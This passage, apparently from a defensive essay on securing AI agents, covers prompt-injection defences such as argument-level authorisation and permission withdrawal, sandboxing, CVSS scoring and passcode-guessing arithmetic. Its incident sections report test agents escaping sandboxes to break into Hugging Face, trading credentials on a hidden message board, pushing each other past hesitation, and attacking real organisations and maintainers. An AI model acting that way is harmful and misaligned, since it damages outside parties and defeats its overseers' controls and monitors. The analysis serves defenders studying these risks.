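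Attackers also did better when they adapted. *APEX* reports a test in which an automated attacker kept rewriting its instructions to get malicious tool calls through. On a selected part of the ASB benchmark, its success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.8% to 26.3%. Separating the planner from untrusted text therefore strongly limits the attack route it was built to close, but a designer has to check separately whether attackers have another route.

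### The right tool with the wrong argument

Many defences check only which tool an agent wants to use. If a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill and an attacker changes only the account number, the payment still passes the check because the agent is using a legitimate tool for the task. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about login credentials, which may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

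ToolFence, Li and colleagues' system, authorises each argument, meaning each value the agent supplies to a tool. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. For example, the recipient of a payment might have to match the name in the user's request exactly, or come from a particular field of a particular bill. Less important arguments are unrestricted.

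An ordinary program then checks every proposed call against the list. If the list allows one payment of $100 to BillPay, the program blocks a second payment to BillPay and the same payment to Mallory. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, another model reviews the request and may add a permission.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models tested. With Qwen3-max, the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, and the agent took 1.63 times as long as an undefended one. Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without the argument checks. Without the reviewer that adds missing permissions, attacks succeeded no more often, but the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack instead of 44.3%.

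Another experiment used 551 recorded or constructed proposals, of which 285 were unauthorised. Checking only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised ones. That fell to 81% when the source of each argument was also checked, to 41% when the stage of the task was added, and to 1.75% when the number of uses was added. The team had added proposals that came at the wrong stage or repeated a used permission, so the size of the last two improvements partly reflects its choice of examples.

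The 1.75% consisted of five proposals from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence confirmed that the number came from the user, but it cannot detect that someone has fooled the user. Taking an argument from a bill has a related weakness, because whoever wrote the bill chose the number.

AgentLAB remained the hardest test. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of its attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% against the undefended agent. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step. The reviewing model, which ToolFence uses to restore the agent's usefulness, may then approve the action.

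*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by separating what suggests an action from what authorises it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to learn the file's location from a search result, so it cannot ignore everything it reads. But if the result also contains an instruction to send a copy to another address, nothing in the user's request supports using that address.

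The system, SARA, records when outside content proposes an action and which values it proposes. If an address from that content turns up later in an innocent-looking search, SARA does not treat the repetition as a reason to trust it. This blocks a simple way around a check that only tests whether a value has appeared before. SARA was tested against 3,528 attacks on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn, whose tasks require more adjustment along the way. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. The two main models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are old, and the attacks came in four fixed styles.

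Like ToolFence, *APEX* fixes in advance which actions a request permits and where their arguments may come from. It also plants unique false values in untrusted content, in places the agent has no reason to draw on for the user's task. If one of these values appears in a proposed action, the agent has used something it should not have, and the system stops the action. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 86.6% of attack-free tasks, compared with 88.7% without a defence. The adaptive attacker that did better against CaMeL also failed against APEX.

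Even then, *APEX* excludes one category of attack from its guarantee. If a user authorises a reply based on an email thread, and an attacker influences only what the reply says, the action and its sources are both permitted, so no check on tools and arguments can detect a false statement in the reply.

### Taking permissions back

Coding agents often keep every permission they receive until the task ends, even though a permission that was appropriate at the start can stop being appropriate partway through. Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied this problem in *Lingering Authority*.

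His system, PORTICO, works from a written contract for each task. In one example, an agent has to add a setting to one file and then carry it through to a second. The agent starts with access to only the first file. When it reaches the second, it can request access, which PORTICO grants temporarily because the contract allows it. PORTICO revokes that access once the tests pass. It runs the tests itself because otherwise the agent could end or extend its own permissions by claiming to have finished.

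Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO blocked all 10 of the agent's attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other version allowed them all. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all 6 forbidden writes to files, and the other version again allowed them all.

These small, constructed tests show that withdrawing permissions works as designed and that leaving this step out has a real effect, but they don't measure how often an attacker would benefit from an old permission. The results also depend on the contract, and if it grants too much, PORTICO will too.

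Withdrawing access to a file does not remove what the agent has already read. If an agent has read a client's tax return, cancelling its access to the folder stops it from reading the return again, but the figures are still in its context. A designer who wants to protect those figures also has to control where the agent can send data, or start a fresh session.

### The accountant's assistant, rebuilt

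Suppose the accountant's developer replaces her assistant, which does everything in a single session, with three parts.

The first part sorts incoming mail. For each message, a program starts a model with no tools and gives it only that message. The model returns a label from a short list, such as "fee enquiry" or "question from a client", and a two-sentence summary. The program rejects any label that is not on the list. For a fee enquiry, it sends the standard fee sheet to the sender's address. For everything else, the accountant sees the summary as plain text, with no links or images.

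The second part carries out her own instructions. If she tells it to send Mr Patel his latest return, a planning model is given only that sentence and a vetted list of tools. A program then allows one email to Mr Patel's address in her client list, with one attachment from his folder. Access to the folder ends when the email is sent.

In the third part, a model without tools receives one client's message and records and drafts a reply. The program sets the recipient and removes invisible characters, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn can carry data that even a careful reader would miss. The accountant reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

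The attack that worked on the old assistant, a fee enquiry containing a false demand for a client's tax return, now fails. The sorting model may not detect that the demand is false, but it can't search files or attach them to its answer, so the attacker receives only a fee sheet. Rewording the message won't get him a tax return by this route, because the protection doesn't rely on the model detecting the deception. Strangers also have little use for the assistant as a free chatbot, since the model never writes to them.

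An attacker can still make the sorting model produce a false summary, for example that a client has cancelled an appointment or that a tax deadline has moved. He could have put the same lie directly in his email, but the accountant may trust her own assistant's summary more than a stranger's message, especially if she stops opening the originals. Giving the model one message at a time at least prevents a hostile email from changing the summaries of other emails.

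An email can also go to a wrong but permitted recipient. Suppose the accountant tells the assistant to send the return to the address in Mr Patel's latest message. If a thief has broken into Mr Patel's mailbox and written that message, the address comes from the source she named, and every check passes. The developer could allow only addresses already in the client list, but then the assistant could not email a client who has changed email address. Fee sheets pose a milder version of this problem, because anyone who forges a sender's address can have them sent to a person who never asked for one. The program should therefore limit how many it sends.

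Drafts are also a risk, because a client's message can influence what the model writes. The damage is smaller than before because the model has only that client's records, as the rule David C relays would require. But a draft can still contain wrong advice that the accountant misses.

She can now say that a stranger's email can make the assistant do no more than send one fee sheet and put one false summary on her screen, as long as the programs work as written and she checks the summary before acting on it. With the old assistant, such an email could have put everything in her mailbox and files at risk.

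These restrictions remove much of what made the old assistant attractive. A stranger who asks at midnight whether she handles partnership returns has to wait until she has seen the question. If a client asks for last year's return to be sent to a mortgage broker, the assistant cannot send it on its own, even though the request is genuine and routine. A question about a couple's joint finances may require the spouse's records, which the drafting model does not have. She also has to read every draft.

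### Whether anyone will accept this

Agent developers might object that users will not accept these restrictions. An agent that waits for permission saves less time, and a competitor can offer one that does not wait. Some evidence supports this objection. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, which suggests that many no longer read them. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for several paid plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. Auto mode lets the agent skip many of those requests.

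Meta concedes part of the objection. It expects its rule to suit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or pointless. Its researchers are studying whether a second AI system could give the approval instead. That would be more convenient, but a model would again be deciding what is safe, and an attacker can try to deceive it too.

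The designers' main reply is that most products do not need a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that nobody can yet secure such an agent, but that one built for a particular job can give up abilities it hardly uses. They argue that an email assistant would lose little by planning its actions before it reads the mail, because a stranger's message should rarely decide what it does. This argument is convincing when the user starts each task, but less so for the accountant, who wanted an assistant that responded to incoming mail without her.

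The newer measurements also support the designers. CaMeL lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by at least 12 percentage points, while ToolFence and *APEX* each lowered it by about 2. During attacks, agents with either of the newer systems completed more of the user's tasks than an undefended agent, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often leaves the user's tasks unfinished. With Qwen3-max, the agent completed 62.1% of tasks under attack when it used ToolFence, compared with 55.2% without a defence.

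But a benchmark consists of tasks that can be written in advance, with a correct result that a program can check. Users also want to give instructions like "deal with whatever is in this email", and *APEX* acknowledges that it cannot fully express such a task, because the user has handed the decision to the email's author. So even if the average loss is only 2 points, a particular customer could completely lose the function they are paying for.

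The accountant can decide this one function at a time. She loses little by having a program send the fee sheet, and she might read a draft before it goes to a client even if a junior employee had written it. The mortgage broker's request is harder, but it may be reasonable to have her approve it with one click, provided the screen shows her the actual address and file rather than the model's description of them.

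None of this helps people who connect tools to a general assistant themselves, whom Willison considers the most exposed. They may add a mail connector one week and a file connector the next without noticing that the combination has all three properties. Meta suggests that tools could come with a declaration of which properties they have, so that software could block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. This would work only if the declarations were true, and the attacks in MCPTox use dishonest tool descriptions.

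## Narrowing networks, credentials, memory and running time

A program can check the recipient of an email because the recipient is one short value. An agent that runs code is much harder to check because it gives its tool a whole program, which could do almost anything. Protection then has to come from limiting the machine that runs the code and what that machine can reach.

These surroundings determine what the agent can do, including which networks it can reach and how long it can run. Suppose the accountant wants an agent to write small programs that look for errors in a client's accounts. She could run it on her laptop, which has an open internet connection and a saved, non-expiring password for the folder with every client's records. Or she could run it on a rented machine that holds a copy of one client's spreadsheet, has no network connection and shuts down after an hour.

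The model and the code tool are the same in both cases. Suppose a cell in the spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to collect all the tax returns and post them to a website. If the agent on the laptop follows it, every client's data is leaked. The agent on the rented machine can't do the same damage, because it has no access to the other returns or to the website.

### What enforces each constraint

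The rented machine is a sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. Software enforces this isolation by separating the sandbox from the physical computer underneath. A container, the lighter kind of sandbox, shares the core of its host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let code out. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which leaves a smaller layer of software to attack.

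Many agents need some network access, for instance to install software. A firewall can allow traffic only to a short list of addresses. It has to run outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot edit the list. Every permitted service also becomes part of the barrier, because a service that can reach the internet may relay the agent's traffic to addresses that are not on the list.

A credential, such as a password or digital key, should open only what the task requires and expire soon afterwards. The service that accepts the credential enforces both conditions. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO withdraws a coding agent's permissions partway through a task and restores an expired permission only after a new event from outside, such as a person's approval. The agent cannot regain it by arguing. If several requests run at once, the system must also recheck the permission at the moment of the action, or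 a request it approved just before the withdrawal will still go through. Narrow credentials do not stop an agent with internet access from looking for passwords that strangers have left exposed online.

The platform that runs a model can limit how many tokens it uses and how long it runs. These limits can help contain accidents, such as Syed and colleagues' example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software. They also leave an agent less time to look for ways around its other restrictions. OpenAI (2026) found in difficult security tests that the longer it let its models work, the more likely they were to start probing their sandbox. However, a limit can also cut off legitimate tasks that need more time.

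A program can hold actions that cannot be undone, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file, until a person approves them. People tire of approving things, so it makes sense to save their attention for such cases. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, with irreversible harm at the top and drafts that a person reviews at the bottom. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model can review commands that need extra permissions.

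Telling the agent what it may not do is a weaker measure, because only the model itself enforces the instruction. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that it acted outside the task's scope or did something the instructions explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. Instructions do make such behavior less likely. In an experiment by OpenAI, models could be over 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

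### What ending a session leaves behind

Restarting an iPhone clears checkm8, and ending an agent's session clears some of what the agent did. The text it was working from is gone, its programs stop, and a disposable machine disappears along with its files. Other effects remain:

- notes that the agent saved in its memory
- files that it edited outside the sandbox
- messages that it sent
- accounts that it created, and credentials that it copied elsewhere

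The owner can delete a note and restore a file from a backup. She can close an account only if she knows it exists, and she cannot recall a message that someone has already read.

Memory is the biggest difference between an AI agent and the iPhone. An iPhone restarts from code that nobody can alter, while an agent with memory starts from notes saved in an earlier session. Syed and colleagues describe two risks of memory that exist even if nobody has planted an instruction in it. An agent can bring up one user's health data in a later session, and attackers can extract private conversations from what it has stored.

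An instruction planted in an agent's memory has more than one chance to work, because the agent rereads it. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which text hidden in the material a GPT-4 agent was reading hijacked the agent about one time in four. Newer models resist far better. But suppose a planted note has a 2% chance of working each time the accountant's original assistant reads it, and the assistant reads it at the start of every session. Over fifty sessions, the note would have about a 64% chance of working at least once if each reading were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to respond to the same words in much the same way each time. Even so, the attacker has to get the note saved only once, and the owner cannot remove it until she finds it.

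### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know the models' full abilities, so it had switched off the filters that protect its public products and relied on sandboxes to contain the models.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal service that could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get out. OpenAI reports that one agent also took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. Controls on outgoing traffic stopped it there until it too went through the software service.

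Once outside, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they combined these with flaws in the company's own systems to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer the test required but thought it would not be enough for the grader, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

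The agents overcame a real barrier to reach the internet. OpenAI had also intended most agents to work separately, but it had done much less to keep them apart. They all held the same credential for the software service, which let them leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. In May, one agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by summer agents were using the service as a message board to trade credentials and divide up the work.

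OpenAI wiped the board on about 5 July, as a side effect of repairing the service, but agents had rebuilt it in another form by 8 July. Those agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the agents more likely to think of using them. Ending a session does not remove behaviour learned in training. By 20 July the cleanup involved disabling 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts they had created.

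A message on the board could work much like a prompt injection, even though no outsider had written it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

The test made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. An agent that cannot solve a task honestly, has a very large budget and rarely gives up will eventually try to cheat.

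An OpenAI team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings, though that account is unflattering to the company.

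OpenAI now runs monitors over its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so the next incident will be a harder test of the monitors.

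### Anthropic's open connection

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither noticed for months.

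These models had no barrier to get past. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

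In July Anthropic said this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because its own instructions had misled them. It has since partly changed its mind. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded session, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models correctly said before every harmful act that their surroundings were simulated.

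Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the original incidents. The filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But new monitors that check chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. This is also a problem for OpenAI's plans, because a monitor that relies on an agent's description of its situation can repeat the agent's mistakes.

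### The Institute's tests

Security staff at AISI discovered the third case on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Seven models had attempted a security exercise on simulated networks a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

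In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages inviting others to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. As at OpenAI, the effects of a run continued after it ended, and the Institute had to ask GitHub to help remove what was left.

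The Institute had relied on its agents to stay within the exercise. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. No technical control made up for this omission. The Institute says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

Some limits did hold. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had started three days earlier. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did not solve the exercise in any run where it misbehaved, partly because it ran out of tokens, but by then it had already approached real people.

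The Institute next tested this behaviour in a simulation. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The environment was limited to simulated systems and that limit held, so the result shows what the model tends to do and involved no breach.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's launch figures, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket also points out that OpenAI's own system card describes the simulated attacks. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different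 situations. But since the two tests rank the models in opposite order, a defender should not loosen an agent's network restrictions just because the agent behaved well in one of them.

### Missing limits and broken ones

The table sets out what each organisation relied on and what it changed afterwards.

| Case | Limit relied on | What happened to it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sandboxes with no direct internet connection | Agents overcame it | Virtual machines for risky work, two independent layers of network control, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work |
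| OpenAI, May to July | Agents working separately | Little enforced it | The shared credential and then the software service removed, and monitors that can call staff at any hour |
| Anthropic, January to July | No internet access | It was missing | Live monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter requirements for partners |
| AISI, July | Agents staying within the exercise | Nothing enforced it | Internet access only with a specific justification, finer network controls and live monitoring |
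| AISI, September | A fully simulated environment | It held | A public update on 1 October about security changes to its tests |

Anthropic's incidents provide almost no evidence about how well isolation works, because the models were not isolated. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all of the incidents. That is plausible, since the models used an open connection and had no reason to attack a closed one. The incidents do provide evidence about how the models behaved and how long an organisation can rely on a limit without noticing that it is missing.

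Only OpenAI's July 2026 case counts against isolation itself. OpenAI had built, tested and deployed the sandbox, and the agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws. Defenders therefore cannot assume that an agent is unable to find new flaws in the software around it, at least if it runs on one of the strongest models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

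How far this case applies to other sandboxes depends on how they are built. OpenAI's sandbox had a path to the internet through a large, complicated service that many agents shared, and those agents had enormous budgets and impossible tasks. The case doesn't show that an agent could escape from a machine with no network. Because of the case, OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each purpose, so that one unknown flaw is not enough for an agent to escape.

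The accountant's machine can run without a network, because her error-checking programs need only the spreadsheet and a few packages that someone can install beforehand. A laboratory whose agents install software as they work has to allow some network access. It can restrict that access, but it has to defend the service the agents connect to as carefully as it defends the sandbox.

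## Putting numbers on a bound

The accountant can describe what a stranger's email can make her rebuilt assistant do. She could also put a figure on some of the limits, such as the hours an attacker needs or the most money he can take. These figures are easy to calculate, but they are only as reliable as their inputs, and an attacker can change some of those inputs by trying harder.

### A severity score for checkm8

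Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, owns the system and publishes the formula in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*. Three of the inputs describe the damage, which is how far an attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system working (availability). Each counts as 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. When the damage stays within one security boundary, the formula is:

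- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

For a flaw with high losses on all three counts, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. Suppose the attack works reliably (0.77) and needs no account on the system (0.85) and no action by the user (0.85). If the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, the attack vector is 0.85 and exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a critical flaw on FIRST's scale.

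If the attacker has to touch the device, the attack vector value falls from 0.85 to 0.2. Exploitability is then 0.91 and the overall score is 6.8, which is medium. Requiring physical access lowers the score more than most other barriers in the formula. A network attack that depends on conditions outside the attacker's control still scores 8.1.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave checkm8 this same score of 6.8 in the flaw's catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-8900* (2025). Hatleback and colleagues had earlier given it 5.6 in the CERT/CC entry, using the older CVSS 2. They rated the loss of integrity as complete and the loss of confidentiality as partial, with no loss of availability.

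Scoring both sets of ratings with both formulas shows where the difference comes from. The table treats CVSS 2's "partial" and "complete" as CVSS 3.1's "low" and "high".

| Ratings of the damage | CVSS 2 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Full loss on all three counts | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The newer formula gives slightly lower scores, so CISA's score is higher only because CISA rated the damage as worse. The disagreement is partly about the Secure Enclave. CISA rated the loss of confidentiality as high even though Apple's description in the catalogue entry repeats that an attacker without the PIN or fingerprint cannot reach the data the Enclave protects. That rating fits FIRST's rule that a scorer should assume the reasonable worst case, since some affected iPhones have no Enclave.

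### What the score leaves out

A version of checkm8 that survived a restart would also score 6.8, because the formula has no input for persistence. The supplemental ratings in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) include how well a system recovers and whether an attacker could automate the attack, but they do not change the score.

The number of people exposed doesn't affect the score either. FIRST treats how many customers have a product as outside the system's scope, so a flaw gets the same score whether it is in a hundred phones or hundreds of millions.

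The score barely depends on whether the flaw can be fixed. An optional adjustment multiplies it by 1 if no fix exists and by 0.95 if the manufacturer has issued one. If Apple had been able to patch checkm8, the patch would have lowered the score from 6.8 to 6.5.

The score can fall when an attack becomes easier to deliver. With the doctored charger for T2 Macs, the attacker no longer has to touch the computer. But a scorer who counted the charger as physical access, and added that the owner has to plug it in, would get 6.6.

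These gaps matter less for ranking flaws, which is what CVSS was built to do. Its designers sorted real flaws into severity groups, then adjusted a formula until it roughly reproduced their judgement. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, checked the result by having 12 CVSS experts compare 66 common types of flaw. The scores differed from the nearest set consistent with the experts' combined judgement by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The scores therefore match expert opinion about severity well, but they are not proportional to harm, so a score of 9.8 rather than 6.8 does not mean 44% more harm. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* warns against using the score alone to assess risk.

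An organisation can rescore a flaw for its own set-up, for instance if it runs the affected program with fewer privileges. Suppose the accountant treats prompt injection as an easy attack over a network. Her original assistant, which could reveal or falsify anything in her files, would score 9.1. The rebuilt one, with a low loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, would score 5.3. The lower score correctly reflects the reduced harm, but a client would learn more from hearing that a hostile email can trigger one fee sheet and one false summary.

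### Guessing a passcode without the retry limit

While the Enclave's limit of ten guesses holds, someone guessing a randomly chosen six-digit passcode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Apple's delays after wrong guesses also stretch those ten attempts over at least 12 hours and 21 minutes.

An attacker who disables the limit and the delays, as blackbird may allow on some chips, still has to make every guess on the phone itself, where Apple has calibrated each guess to take about 80 milliseconds. Trying all the six-digit passcodes would therefore take 1,000,000 × 0.08 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

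On average he would succeed halfway through, after 11 hours. MacRumors' *iPhone Cracking Methods Like GrayKey Box Can Guess a Six-Digit Password* (2018) reports the same estimate from Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, for tools that bypass the limit. The attacker can now make about 556,000 guesses in the 12 hours and 21 minutes that ten guesses used to take.

Adding letters to a passcode lengthens the time needed to guess it far more than faster guessing shortens it. Six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits allow 36⁶ combinations, about 2.18 billion. Trying them all at 80 milliseconds each takes about 5.5 years, and a seventh character raises that to roughly 199 years.

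Apple's figure works out to 12.5 guesses a second, and measured rates on T2 Macs are close to that. Passware (2022), which sells password-recovery tools to police and forensic firms, gives an average of 10 to 20 guesses a second for its T2 product. The table applies both figures to a full search.

| Random passcode or password | Combinations | At Apple's 80 milliseconds | At Passware's T2 rates |
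|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 8 to 17 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 14 to 28 hours |
| Six lower-case letters and digits | 2.18 billion | 5.5 years | 3.4 to 6.9 years |

The iPhone 5 and 5c provide another check. They have no Secure Enclave, so the operating system enforces the limit on guesses, and Elcomsoft could switch that limit off. Its tool then made 13.6 guesses a second and needed up to 21 hours for a six-digit passcode. Passware and Elcomsoft have a commercial reason to quote high speeds, but their figures agree well with each other and with Apple's.

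All these times assume that the owner chose the passcode at random, which few people do. Elcomsoft's *Passcode Unlock and Physical Acquisition of iPhone 4, 5 and 5c* describes trying the most common six-digit codes first, which takes 5 minutes, and then every possible date of birth, which takes another hour and a half. A passcode that is someone's birthday would therefore be found in under two hours, rather than up to 22.

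The same problem explains a confusing claim about Macs. 9to5Mac's *T2 Mac security vulnerability means passwords can now be cracked* reported that Passware's tool could crack a typical six-character password in around 10 hours at about 15 guesses a second. At that speed, trying every six-character combination of just lower-case letters and digits would take 4.6 years. The 10 hours matches the time needed to try Passware's list of 550,000 common passwords, so a random six-character password that isn't on the list could still take years to crack.

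The delay calculated from the passcode arithmetic is therefore a bound only for a limited period, and only if the passcode is random. A thief who keeps an iPhone for a weekend can try every six-digit code. The owner might use those hours to change bank passwords, but can't change what is in the photographs and messages.

### Fifty hostile emails

The accountant can't count the possible prompt injections the way a phone's owner can count the possible passcodes, because a stranger can always write another email. The inputs in this example are invented to show the effect of repeated attempts.

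Suppose she receives 50 hostile emails a year, and each has a 2% chance of making an assistant do what the attacker wants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is therefore 64%, the same as for the planted note that an assistant rereads in fifty sessions.

A better model might cut the success rate to 0.5%, which would lower her yearly risk to 22%. But email costs almost nothing to send. If attackers respond by sending ten times as many, the chance of at least one success becomes 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%, which is higher than her risk before the improvement. To keep the yearly risk below 1% against 500 emails, she would need a model that fails about once in 50,000 attempts.

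Real attempts are not independent. At the 4.7% success rate that Gray Swan measured for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, a hundred independent attempts would have succeeded at least once 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Some situations are presumably much harder to exploit than others, so repeated failures in one situation suggest that the next attempt there is less likely to succeed. But an attacker who learns from each failure makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula therefore shows how quickly a small risk can grow with repeated attempts, but it does not give an upper limit.

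A single customer might reasonably hope to avoid a successful attack, but the company that sells the assistant has to plan for thousands of them. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 hostile emails a year and 0.5% of those emails succeed, there will be 2,500 successful attacks a year on average.

The Enclave avoids this growth with a counter that every guess has to go through. An email program could block a sender after ten suspicious messages, but the attacker can then open another account.

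### A cap on payments

The accountant can cap some losses no matter how many attacks succeed. Suppose she lets an assistant pay small bills from a business account, and her bank limits the assistant's payments to a total of $200 a day. An attacker who controlled the assistant every day for a year could take at most 365 × $200, or $73,000.

That calculation does not use the success rate. The ceiling would still be $73,000 if a new jailbreak raised the rate from 2% to 100%, or if attackers sent a million emails.

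$73,000 is a large sum for a small firm, but the loss reaches that figure only if nobody notices the thefts for a whole year. If the accountant checks the account every 31 days and stops the payments when she finds a false one, the most she can lose is $6,200. With a weekly check, it is $1,400. She then becomes one of the enforcers, because these lower limits hold only if she does the checks.

The details of the cap matter as well:

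- It has to cover all payments together. A limit of $200 per recipient is no ceiling if the attacker can keep adding recipients.
- Five assistants with separate caps can lose five times as much.
- If the day's allowance resets at midnight, an attacker can take $400 within a few minutes.
- The assistant must have no way to raise the cap. If the bank confirms a new limit through a link sent by email, an assistant that reads her email may be able to approve it.

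The cap will also block a genuine $900 bill, which she will have to pay herself. It limits only the money that leaves through this account, not what a client might claim from her after a leak of tax records.

### Three layers with the same weakness

Defenders often combine imperfect safeguards. Suppose a detector screens the accountant's incoming mail, the model is trained to resist hostile instructions, and she reviews each payment herself. Suppose also that each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks, or 1 in 1,000.

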